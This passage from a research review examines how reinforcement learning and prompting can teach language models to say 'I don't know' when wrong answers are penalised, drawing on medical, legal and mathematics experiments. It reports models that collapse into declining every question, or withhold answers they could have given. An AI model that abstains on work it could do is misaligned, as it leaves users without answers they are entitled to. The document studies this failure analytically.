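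Abstention was much less precise in medicine. The model trained with λ = 1 declined 2,020 MedMCQA questions, and the always-answering model got 37.6% of these right. This implies that the always-answering model got about 62% of the remaining questions right. The λ = 1 model got 59.3% of those remaining questions right, so its improvement came from skipping harder questions rather than from learning more medicine.

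As the penalty rises, the declined questions become nearly the whole test, so the two rates have to converge. The model trained with λ = 5 declined 3,958 of the 4,183 MedMCQA questions, and the always-answering model got about 1,880 of those right, some by luck. If that model guessed at random among four options whenever it could not work out the answer, it worked out about 30% of the declined questions, or nearly 1,200. Those count as false abstentions, but declining them was still the better policy if the λ = 5 model could not distinguish them from the rest, because answering all 3,958 would have lost more than two points per question on average at λ = 5.

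A model's stated reasons for abstaining do not help distinguish good abstentions from needless ones. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 responses in which a model declined to answer a logic puzzle. In 59% of them, the model cited time or effort, as in "This is taking too long". The wording was similar whether the model had avoided a wrong answer or withheld a right one. In one puzzle, the model trained with λ = 10 followed the same reasoning that had led the always-answering model to the solution, then abstained one step before the end. This is not surprising, since the reward depends only on the final answer. Clinicians should therefore not read much into the explanation that comes with "I don't know".

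### Collapse into constant abstention

In Jha and colleagues' experiment, Granite declined every question at a threshold of 65%. At the next lower setting, 71% of its answers were correct, so it probably could have answered some questions accurately enough at 65% too. Mohamadi and colleagues' small model likewise declined every logic puzzle when they trained it with λ = 20. With λ = 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80. By step 300 it declined only 10% of them and still declined over 95% of the hard ones, so a developer who stopped the run at step 80 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the penalty.

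*KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) calls this the abstention trap and traces it to the groups of answers that GRPO compares. Early in training, many questions get no correct answers, so their groups contain only errors and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining always has a positive advantage. Among the groups that influenced abstention, these were the most common, so the model learned to abstain before it learned which questions it could answer. Once every response to a question is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and training on that question stops. In one of the paper's runs, with small batches of 64 questions, the model reached 100% abstention and never recovered.

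In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent, a model that looks things up over several steps before answering. It received 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining. This is equivalent to a penalty of about 0.05 for wrong answers, so the agent should have declined only when its chance of being right was below 5%. Instead it declined 99.9% of the time. With no reward for declining, the same agent answered 49% of questions correctly, so its average score fell from 0.49 points to 0.05. Since declining so often earned less reward, the collapse was a failure of training. Dividing by the standard deviation helps explain it, because in groups that contain only errors and abstentions, a gap of 0.05 produces the same advantage as a gap of 5.

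A model may also decline every question because it cannot reach the threshold, as was probably the case for the medical model trained with λ = 10. Changing the training procedure can prevent a collapse, but it would not help a model in that position.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a rough way to predict the outcome by treating training as a race between learning to answer and learning to decline. At the start, the study's model was right on 70% of its answers to problems with numerical solutions, so the average answer broke even at a penalty of about 2.3. With a penalty 1.25 times as high, answering needed 75% accuracy to break even. The model passed that within 40 steps and went on answering 94% of the problems. With a penalty four times the original break-even value, answering needed 90% accuracy. In two runs, the model's accuracy reached only 80% and 77%, and it stopped answering within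 80 steps.

Accuracy rose by a similar amount at a quarter of the break-even penalty, where the model hardly ever abstained, which suggests that the rise did not come mainly from skipping hard problems. The break-even rule is only approximate. The medical model started at 48% accuracy, so its break-even penalty was about 0.9, but it still answered some questions with λ = 5.

### Models that never try declining

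Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the model's sampled responses. Before Jha and colleagues trained Granite on MATH, it said "I don't know" in 0.03% of its responses. Training used groups of eight responses per problem, so at that rate only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention. After training, the model answered 66% of the problems correctly and 34% incorrectly, and never abstained.

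They then prepared the model with supervised training, using "I don't know" as the target for a random 30% of the questions. After reward training, this version was right on 35% of questions, wrong on 26%, and declined 39%. It had learned to abstain, but compared with the version that answered everything, it gave 31 fewer right answers per hundred questions and only eight fewer wrong ones, a trade that is worthwhile only if λ is above about 3.9. When it did answer, it was right 57% of the time, less often than the version that answered everything. Reward training did not undo the harm done by teaching the model to decline at random.

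Training the model to say "I don't know" on the questions it had got wrong led to worse results on MATH, with 21% right and 34% wrong, although choosing the targets this way ought to work better. Jha and colleagues think this is because the model was already declining to answer about 60% of the time when reward training began. They suggest limiting "I don't know" examples to 20–30% of the data.

Zhang, Fan and their team first trained a search agent to imitate 5,000 searches by a stronger model. This stopped the agent from collapsing, as it had before, when declining earned a fixed reward. It declined 24% of the questions with a reward of 0.2 and 44% with a reward of 0.8. At 0.8, the agent should answer only when it is at least 80% confident, but only 75% of its answers were right, so it still answered too often for that reward.

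### Adjusting the reward question by question

The search-agent study also replaced the fixed reward with one that depends on the question. If the agent was right on a share p of its attempts at a question before this training, declining earns

1 − p^γ

where γ, which the researchers call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. For a question with p = 0.3, declining earns 0.7 points when γ = 1 and about 0.21 when γ = 0.2. The program then lowers the reward if the agent is declining more often than expected across the batch, and raises it if the agent is declining too rarely.

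With γ = 0.2, the prepared agent got 52.9% right and 27.9% wrong. With a fixed reward of 0.2, it made almost the same number of errors but got only 48.8% right. The adjusted reward also prevented the collapse in unprepared agents, which declined 25% of questions at this setting.

Gao and colleagues adjust the reward for each question according to whether any response in the group is right. If at least one is right, the question counts as solvable, and both errors and abstentions score −1. If none is right, "I don't know" scores +1. Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use an ordinary reward that gives credit only for right answers, so a group containing only errors and abstentions does not push the model toward either. The model can then learn to answer before the incentive to abstain becomes dominant. In the second stage, all questions use the adjusted reward.

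Gao and colleagues got worse results when they removed either half of the first stage. When they used only the right-or-nothing reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward. When they left that reward out, right answers on general-knowledge questions fell from 43% to 36%.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge and also tested it on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The last three columns are calculated from their results.

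| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Conditional accuracy | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% | 56% | 11.9 | −163.7 |
| Three-way reward, λ = 1 | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% | 91% | 35.0 | 19.0 |
| KARL | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% | 86% | 48.2 | 10.2 |

KARL kept all of the original model's right answers, on average, and removed more than three quarters of its errors. For most uses that is clearly the better model. But it made more than twice as many errors as the model trained with the simple three-way reward, which scores higher once the penalty for each error exceeds about 3.4 points. A hospital may want the caution that looks excessive by the researchers' measure.

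Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, point out a problem with changing the reward for abstaining directly. Suppose a group has one right answer, five wrong ones and two "I don't know"s. Under the three-way reward with λ = 1, the right answer has an advantage of 2.12. If the reward for abstaining is raised from 0 to, say, 0.67 because only one attempt in six succeeded, the group's average and spread also rise, and the right answer's advantage drops to 1.54. The model then learns less from a rare success on a hard question.

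TIAR therefore computes the advantages first, then adds 1 − 2p to the advantages of abstentions only, where p is the success rate of the attempts. In this group, it adds 0.67 to each abstention's advantage and leaves the right answer's advantage at 2.12.

The argument is sound, but the measured gains are small. TIAR beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets, about what chance would give, and Pan and colleagues trained each model only once. Applying the correction at 30% strength gave much worse results than applying it fully or not at all, for no obvious reason. With one run per setting, the drop could come from unstable training rather than the correction's strength.

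None of these three methods is designed for a high penalty. TIAR's correction changes sign at a success rate of 50%, which is the threshold for λ = 1. Ignoring its batch-wide correction, the search agent's reward makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50% at γ = 1 and above about 25% at γ = 0.2, so its most cautious setting also corresponds to λ = 1. KARL has no caution setting, and its threshold changes with the model's behaviour. Answering is worthwhile above about a 20% chance of being right if seven other responses attempt the question, and above 50% if only one other does.

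A developer could adapt TIAR by adding λ − (1 + λ)p instead, which changes sign at the confidence threshold for any penalty. It is not yet known whether training would stay stable with λ = 5, where the correction can be five times as large.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives the abstention trap mathematically and argues that any reward for declining is unlikely to be a good solution. It suggests something closer to rewarding the model for right answers and for reporting its confidence accurately, which allows the threshold to be chosen after training.

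### What a legal version would need

No one seems to have published a legal counterpart to the medical experiment. The nearest work is *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which is about models that score legal answers. Its labelling instructions divide responses into attempts, abstentions and unusable text, and a yes-or-no answer or a legal conclusion counts as an attempt even if it comes with caveats. A penalty for wrong legal answers would need a similar rule, because otherwise a model could avoid the penalty by adding "but you should consult a lawyer" to every wrong answer.

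The larger obstacle is checking the answers. A program can look up whether a cited case exists, but can't easily check whether it supports the point. If the reward depended only on whether the case exists, a model would receive the full reward for citing a real case for something the court never decided. Courts already see many such errors, and this training might make them more common. Multiple-choice questions are easier to grade. Demir's test removes the correct ruling from a list of options, so it could supply training questions whose right answer is "none of these".

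A reward can also work without an answer key. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response 1 point if a second model found no conflict between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 if it found any. "I don't know" conflicts with nothing, so it earns as much as a right answer. By the general formula, that puts the confidence threshold at 100%, and a model trained only to maximise this reward would never risk an answer. A separate term in the training objective counters this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the model's score on any of their tests of general ability fell by more than 10%.

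The method reduced wrong answers by 44% on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, and by 22% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. When told to guess, the model was about as accurate as before, so it had kept its knowledge. A law firm could use statutes and judgments in place of web pages. However, the check looks only for contradictions, so it could miss a wrong answer if the passage it uses covers only a related point. The firm would also have no direct way to set λ, because how cautious the model becomes depends on how strongly the second term limits changes to the model.

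Many legal questions cannot be answered until the client supplies another fact, such as the state or the date of an injury. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses a reward suited to such questions. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies what is missing. It loses points for declining a question it could have solved. A litigant who asks about a filing deadline would find "that depends on which state you are in" more useful than "I don't know". To train a legal model this way, lawyers would have to write down the missing fact for each unanswerable question, because a second model grades the reply against that reference.

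## Letting users state how cautious the model should be

A model trained with a fixed penalty for wrong answers is equally cautious with everyone. A hospital may want the model to decline more often when a new nurse asks about a dose than when a pharmacist does, and a law firm may accept more risk in a first draft than in a final brief. The simplest way to vary its caution would be to state the penalty in the question and have a single model adjust its answers accordingly.

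### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on 11 existing models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt allowed the model to reply "I don't know", listed the points for each outcome and asked for the answer with the highest expected score. A wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and a control version stated no penalty.

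On MedQA, no model declined any question in about 70,000 replies. With a penalty of 100, even the most accurate model would score about −5 points per question, far worse than if it had declined every question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models typically declined less than 1% of the time.

The models responded more to the stated penalty on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. GPT-4o declined 4.9% of the questions when the prompt stated no penalty and 20.8% when the penalty was 100. For DeepSeek-V3, the share rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. These changes are in the right direction but far too small. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, and none of the 11 models got more than 74% of these questions right.

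In one reply, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned that "I don't know" was the safest choice because a problem about two salaries was ambiguous, but it then gave a figure anyway. The program marked the figure wrong, but it is correct if both salaries rose by 40%, which is a natural reading of the problem. Some of the errors counted in such tests may therefore come from mistakes in the answer key.

A model might ignore the penalty because it can't estimate how likely it is to be right, or because it doesn't use that estimate when deciding whether to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, separated these explanations by asking ten models to answer or decline each question and state their confidence, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The stated confidence rightly hardly changed with the penalty, since a penalty doesn't affect the chance of being right.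 But the share of declined questions hardly changed either.

They then checked whether each decision followed the threshold rule, given the model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini's decisions agreed with the rule only 26% of the time when the penalty was 10 or more. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

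Having separate software apply the rule to the model's stated confidence worked better. This raised GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09, but all ten models still scored below the 0 they would have received for declining every question. Their stated confidence was much too high. For GPT-5-mini, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 58 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that models' stated confidence often reflects their uncertainty, but that the models don't use it to decide whether to answer. On these questions, stated confidence was also a poor measure of uncertainty.

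GPT-4o does seem to use some internal measure of confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found, in an experiment whose prompts stated no threshold, that GPT-4o was more likely to abstain when it gave its answer a low probability. This probability predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or the other factors tested. GPT-4o therefore appears to have its own cut-off, which a stated penalty moves only a little.

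### Splitting the decision into steps

To follow a stated penalty, a model has to answer the question, estimate its chance of being right, and compare the expected scores of answering and abstaining. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models fail at one of these steps or at combining them, using six 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

In the most extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the models should always have declined. On GPQA they declined only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers offered the same payoffs as a gamble on one of four boxes, with no question to answer, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. They could compare the payoffs correctly, but usually failed to do so while answering a science question.

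The researchers then tried separating the steps in two ways. One listed all three steps in a single prompt, and the other used three prompts in a row, passing each result to the next. The table shows the average score of the six models on MedQA, where 1 is a perfect score and declining every question scores 0.

| Points for right / wrong | Equivalent λ | Scoring not stated | Scoring stated | Steps in one prompt | Three separate prompts |
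|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −8 | 8 | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.16 |
| 1 / −4 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 4 / −1 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 8 / −1 | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Neither telling the models how answers would be scored nor listing the steps in one prompt made much difference. Splitting the steps into three separate prompts helped considerably when the penalty for errors was high, and GPT-4o's score at the highest penalty rose from 0.16 to 0.48. But the six-model average stayed below zero, so a hospital using a typical model from this group would still have done better without one.

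When the penalty for errors was low, three prompts lowered the scores slightly because the models declined questions they should have attempted. With 4 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, even a random guess among four options gains a quarter of a point on average. Models sometimes skipped the arithmetic at high penalties too. In one case, a model was 95% confident but declined because a wrong answer would lose 8 points, although answering would have gained 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points on average.

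### Paying the model to decline

The most encouraging results from prompting are in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026). The prompt asks for the model's confidence, states the scoring (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know"), and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. These payoffs set a confidence threshold of 70%, equivalent to λ = 2.33, by the general formula.

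They tested it on PopQA, the set of questions about obscure facts. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Model | Prompt | Coverage | Selective risk | Points per hundred questions with λ = 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 53% | −75 |
| | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 8 |
| | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | −10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 99.9% | 44% | −48 |
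| | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 70% | 33% | −6 |
| | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | −5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96% | 68% | −123 |
| | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.2% | 12% | 0 |
| | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | −32 |

The models made many fewer errors with I-CALM than when given the question alone. Llama also kept answering with I-CALM, whereas the plain instruction to say "I don't know" made it decline almost every question. But a model that follows a 70% threshold should be wrong on fewer than 30% of its answers, and all three models were wrong more often than that. Under the announced payoffs, I-CALM scored worse than declining every question would have.

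To test whether the models declined the right questions, the researchers asked for a best guess after each abstention. They measured how much more often a model declined questions it would get wrong than questions it would get right. On average, I-CALM improved this measure by 28.7% compared with using a threshold on stated confidence to answer the same share of questions. Most of the average gain came from Llama, the oldest of the three models, where the measure rose by 78%. It rose by 16% for Gemini and fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini.

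All three parts of the prompt affected GPT-5 mini's behaviour. Removing the payoffs raised its coverage to 76% and its selective risk to 43%. Removing the request for confidence lowered coverage to 25%. The principles probably matter more than one might expect, since removing them raised selective risk from 36% to 42%.

Zong and colleagues also multiplied each payoff by 100, one at a time, using a prompt without the principles. The thresholds in this table follow from the general formula.

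| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Confidence threshold | Declined, of those it would get wrong | Answered, of those it would get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

GPT-5 mini's behaviour hardly changed when the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 to 100, though it should have started declining nearly every question it wasn't certain of. Raising the reward for declining had a large effect, but the model still answered some questions when "I don't know" earned 40 points, which is more than a right answer earned, so it should have declined them all.

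The size of this reward may matter less than whether there is one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave open-weight models a scoring rule in which declining earns t points. Raising t barely changed how often they declined. The paper suggests that this fits with I-CALM if models respond mainly to whether declining earns anything. It also cites an experiment in which an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty, and another in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a stated threshold of only 10%.

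Prompts can change how often a model declines to answer, as one added line did for GPT-5-mini in Kalai and colleagues' test. But the experiments have not shown that a model can reliably adjust its caution as the stated penalty rises.

The open-model test dates from November 2026, so the problem persists. Leading closed models released since mid-2026 may do better, but no one seems to have published a similar test of them. A developer can easily check a model by asking it the same few hundred questions with stated penalties of 1 and 20. If coverage is almost the same at both penalties, a caution setting that only changes the prompt would mislead users.

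### Training one model on many penalties

A developer could instead train a model to follow the penalty stated in its prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a version of their mathematics model this way. For each training problem, they drew a penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, stated it in the prompt and used it in the reward.

The mixed-penalty model declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. That comparison depends heavily on the highest penalty, because the separate models' abstention rate rose by only 13 points between λ = 0 and λ = 5, then by another 21 at λ = 10. The mixed-penalty model also scored slightly below a model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five penalties.

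The average matters because of what happens when a model ignores the stated penalty. Let R be the share of questions it gets right and W the share it gets wrong. Its average score at a penalty of λ is R − λW. If R and W are the same whatever the prompt states, the average over all five penalties is

R − (0 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 10)/5 × W = R − 3.6W

This is the same as the score for training with λ = 3.6. The best model under that score applies the same confidence threshold, 3.6/4.6 or 78%, to every user.

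A model that follows the stated penalty can score higher than one that ignores it, but only on some questions. If a model is 70% sure of an answer, answering gives an expected score of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 points at penalties of 0, 1 and 2, while declining is better at penalties of 5 and 10. Following the penalty therefore scores 0.24 points on average across the five penalties, compared with 0 for always declining and −0.38 for always answering.

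When the model is 95% sure of an answer, answering is best at all five penalties, so the model gains nothing by adjusting to the stated penalty. Many of the training problems were probably like this, because the mathematics model was usually right even without a penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the changing penalty acts partly as noise during training, and cite earlier evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple rules first.

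Wu, Liu and colleagues reported a similar failure with a method they call explicit risk thresholding. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, drawing a threshold t between 0 and 1 for each problem and setting the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). The model's error and refusal rates hardly changed with the threshold in the prompt. The model also declined too often at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, so it often got fewer questions right than a model with ordinary reward training.

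The average penalty may help explain this. The penalty is 1 when t = 0.5, 99 when t = 0.99 and 999 when t = 0.999. If every value of t is equally likely, these rare, huge penalties make the average infinite, so a model that ignores t should decline everything it isn't certain of. This is only a rough explanation, because the training used GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their spread and so weakens the largest penalties.

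*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives 1 − t points for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. Rescaling the rewards this way would avoid the infinite average. A model that ignores t should then answer when its chance of being right exceeds the average threshold, which is 50% if all values of t are equally likely. With Mohamadi and colleagues' five penalties, the single threshold would be 58% instead of 78%.

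Multiplying all the points by the same number has no effect on a model trained with one fixed penalty, but when training mixes several penalties, the scale of the points for each one changes how much it counts towards the average. Developers therefore need to choose the scale deliberately. Rescaling should prevent a few extreme penalties from determining how the model behaves for all users, though it does not make the model follow its prompt.

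Some researchers argue that a small model may only have the capacity to learn one level of caution, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) attributes the difficulty of teaching several levels to the training method. It introduces RLEC, a method in which the prompt states a confidence target and the model decides whether to answer. The trained model's average accuracy across eight benchmarks rose with the target. The paper describes this as the first time a single language model has been successfully trained to follow such targets.

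One success shows that mixed training can work. A hospital would still need to check that answers given at a target of 90% are right at least 90% of the time on its own questions, because accuracy could rise with each increase in the target and still fall short of every target. Wu, Liu and colleagues instead trained their model to report its confidence, so that software could apply the user's threshold afterwards.

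### Switching between models

Until mixed training is more reliable, a developer can offer a caution setting by keeping several models, each trained with a different fixed penalty, and sending each question to the one that matches the user's choice. This requires more storage and a separate training run for every setting, but the user gets a level of caution that the developer has measured.

Mohamadi and colleagues also tried using their models in sequence on competition mathematics. The most cautious model gets the question first, and if it declines, the next most cautious one tries. A user could choose where the sequence stops.

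| Training penalties of the models, in order | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average number of models used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 1.00 |
| 10, 5 | 82.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 1.34 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 1.46 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.58 |

The sequence gives a much wider range of caution than the mixed-penalty model. But sending the question straight to the last model in the chosen sequence works almost as well, is simpler, and uses only one model per question. The model trained with λ = 5, for example, got 81.8% right and 5.2% wrong by itself.

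### Training on the worst outcomes

In some research on "risk-averse" language models, the aim is instead to make a model's worst replies less bad, even if its average reply gets no better. The usual measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes.

Suppose a model continues the same rude comment five times, and a program scores the replies 10, 8, 6, 2 and −16, where higher means less harmful. The CVaR for α = 1 is the average of all five scores, which is 2. For α = 0.4, it is the average of the worst two, −7, and for α = 0.2, it is the worst score, −16. A second model whose replies score 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1 has a lower average of 1, but its CVaR for α = 0.4 is higher, at −0.5. Ordinary reward training would favor the first model, while training with α = 0.4 would favor the second. A smaller α therefore means more caution, as does a larger λ.

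Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, trained small models this way to continue film reviews positively and online comments without abuse. The model completes a batch of prompts, and a second model scores the results. Early in training, the update uses every completion, so that the model also learns from its successes. The update then gradually narrows to the lowest-scoring share, α.

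On the most negative film reviews, the method produced an average sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 after standard reward training. The scores varied considerably between the three training runs (standard deviations of about 0.5 and 0.4), so the size of the gain is uncertain. The method also reduced toxicity in two sets of comments, but it made the text slightly less fluent on the reviews.

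Each of these models has a fixed α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model that takes α as an input. Their training relies on another way of writing CVaR:

the highest value, over all choices of η, of η − (average shortfall below η)/α

An outcome's shortfall is how far it lies below η, or zero if it lies above. In the five-reply example with α = 0.4, the best choice is η = 2. Only the reply scoring −16 falls short, by 18 points, so the average shortfall is 18/5 = 3.6 and the result is 2 − 3.6/0.4 = −7, as before. A small additional network learns η during training, so every reply can contribute to the update without the program ranking them.

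The researchers compared three ways of supplying α: writing it in the prompt, using it to adjust the model's final layer, and using it to adjust the model's attention parameters, which control how it combines information from different parts of the text. Both adjustments worked better than the prompt. The attention method added about 1% to the number of parameters.

The researchers trained the model on α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it on values in between. On a safety test, it scored 8.54 at α = 0.2 and 9.19 at α = 0.8. Models trained separately for those values scored almost the same, at 8.58 and 9.21. However, a model trained only at α = 0.1 scored 8.48 and 9.14, a difference well within the variation between runs. A single cautious model would have served nearly every user on that test, so the result is weak evidence that people need an adjustable one.

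The model followed α better when the number acted directly on its parameters than when it appeared in the text. This is the more useful finding for abstention, because a developer could try the same with λ. However, most of the evidence comes from a model with only 70 million parameters, and it concerns writing less harmful text, which is a different skill from recognising a doubtful answer.

Neither method teaches a model to abstain. Their scoring models rate sentiment, toxicity or harm, and the reward has no separate value for "I don't know". A fluent, polite reply with the wrong filing deadline could get a high score.

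Combining CVaR with the three-way reward would not add much either. Suppose a model is 70% sure of an answer and λ = 1. Answering is worth 0.4 points on average. Over many attempts, the worst 40% of outcomes would consist of the 30% that are wrong and another 10% that are right, with an average of −0.5, so CVaR with α = 0.4 favours declining. Working through the same steps for any question gives a confidence threshold of

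1 − α/(1 + λ)

With α = 0.4 and λ = 1, this threshold is 80%, the same as in ordinary training with λ = 4. When every wrong answer to a question loses the same number of points, a developer can get the same decision as CVaR by raising λ in ordinary training. When some wrong answers are much worse than others, CVaR differs by giving extra weight to the worst errors, but only if the grader can distinguish them from less serious ones.

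## Setting a confidence threshold after training

A developer can also decide after training when the model should abstain. The model answers every question, each answer gets a score estimating how likely it is to be right, and software withholds answers that score below a threshold. A hospital could require 95% confidence for questions about doses and 70% for less risky questions, and change either threshold without retraining the model. How well this works depends on how accurate the scores are.

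### A reward for accurate confidence

After their model failed to follow a threshold stated in the prompt, Wu and colleagues trained it to state its confidence with each answer. Software gives the answer if the stated confidence is at least the user's threshold. The developer doesn't need to know that threshold during training, because the reward is an average over all possible thresholds.

At any one threshold, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns −1 and abstaining earns 2t − 1. By the general formula, these values make answering worthwhile when the chance of being right is above t. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 count equally, the average has two parts:

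- At thresholds below p, the software gives the answer. These make up a share p of the range, so they contribute p if the answer is right and −p if it is wrong.
- At thresholds above p, the software abstains and earns 2t − 1. Integrating this from p to 1 gives p − p².

The total is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, or

2p · correct − p²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the real chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which equals q² − (p − q)². This is highest when p = q, so the model does best by stating its real chance. With a real chance of 70%, stating 70% earns 0.49 points on average, stating 95% earns 0.43 and stating 50% earns 0.45. The highest possible reward, q², also rises with q, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

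*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward but builds it differently. Its method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives one point for a right answer, then subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong).

They also show that some scores that encourage accurate confidence would also encourage wrong answers. If the reward used the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome instead of the squared difference, a model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points, even if it accurately stated 50% confidence. It could earn 0 by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The squared difference can never exceed 1, which removes this incentive.

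### How well trained confidence works

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They used the AUROC to measure how well the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.90 with the new reward, compared with 0.79 after ordinary reward training and 0.71 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. The model lost no accuracy, solving 39.5% of the problems compared with 36.1% after ordinary training.

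The same model got only 5.8% of the factual questions in SimpleQA right. Training improved how well its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, raising its AUROC there from 0.56 to 0.70. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration transfers to subjects the model knows little about, but its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 46 percentage points on average. With a threshold of 50%, the model would have answered at least 40 of every 100 questions wrongly. A hospital should therefore not assume that confidence trained on mathematics will be reliable in medicine.

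Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, much as a legal search tool might miss a relevant statute. The table compares RLCR with three ways of getting a confidence score after training with an ordinary reward. The calibration gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

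| Source of the score | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: calibration gap | Six other tests: AUROC | Six other tests: calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.50 | 37 | 0.50 | 46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 63.0% | 0.72 | 36 | 0.60 | 42 |
| Second model trained to predict errors | 63.0% | 0.66 | 7 | 0.58 | 24 |
| Stated confidence, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 3 | 0.68 | 21 |

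After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was uninformative. Its accuracy was 63%, and the 37-point gap between confidence and accuracy is what one would see if its stated confidence were 100% on every answer.

Token probability, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, was badly calibrated but ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR did. A developer who chooses the threshold on held-out questions needs only a good ranking, so token probability would have worked about as well on HotpotQA. RLCR was clearly better on the six other tests, but a gap of 21 points is still too large to take its percentages literally.

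### Trained confidence against fixed penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues compared RLCR with their fixed-penalty models on the same competition mathematics problems. They trained one RLCR model and, for each penalty λ, withheld each answer whose stated confidence was below λ/(1+λ). Coverage and selective risk follow from their reported rates, and the last column shows how many more points per hundred problems the fixed-penalty model scored than the RLCR model.

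| Penalty λ | Threshold | Coverage: RLCR | Coverage: fixed penalty | Selective risk: RLCR | Selective risk: fixed penalty | Lead of the fixed-penalty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 99.9% | 11.3% | 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 94% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 87% | 92% | 6.7% | 6.6% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 83% | 87% | 87% | 6.7% | 6.0% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 91% | 45% | 66% | 5.7% | 4.2% | 18.6 |

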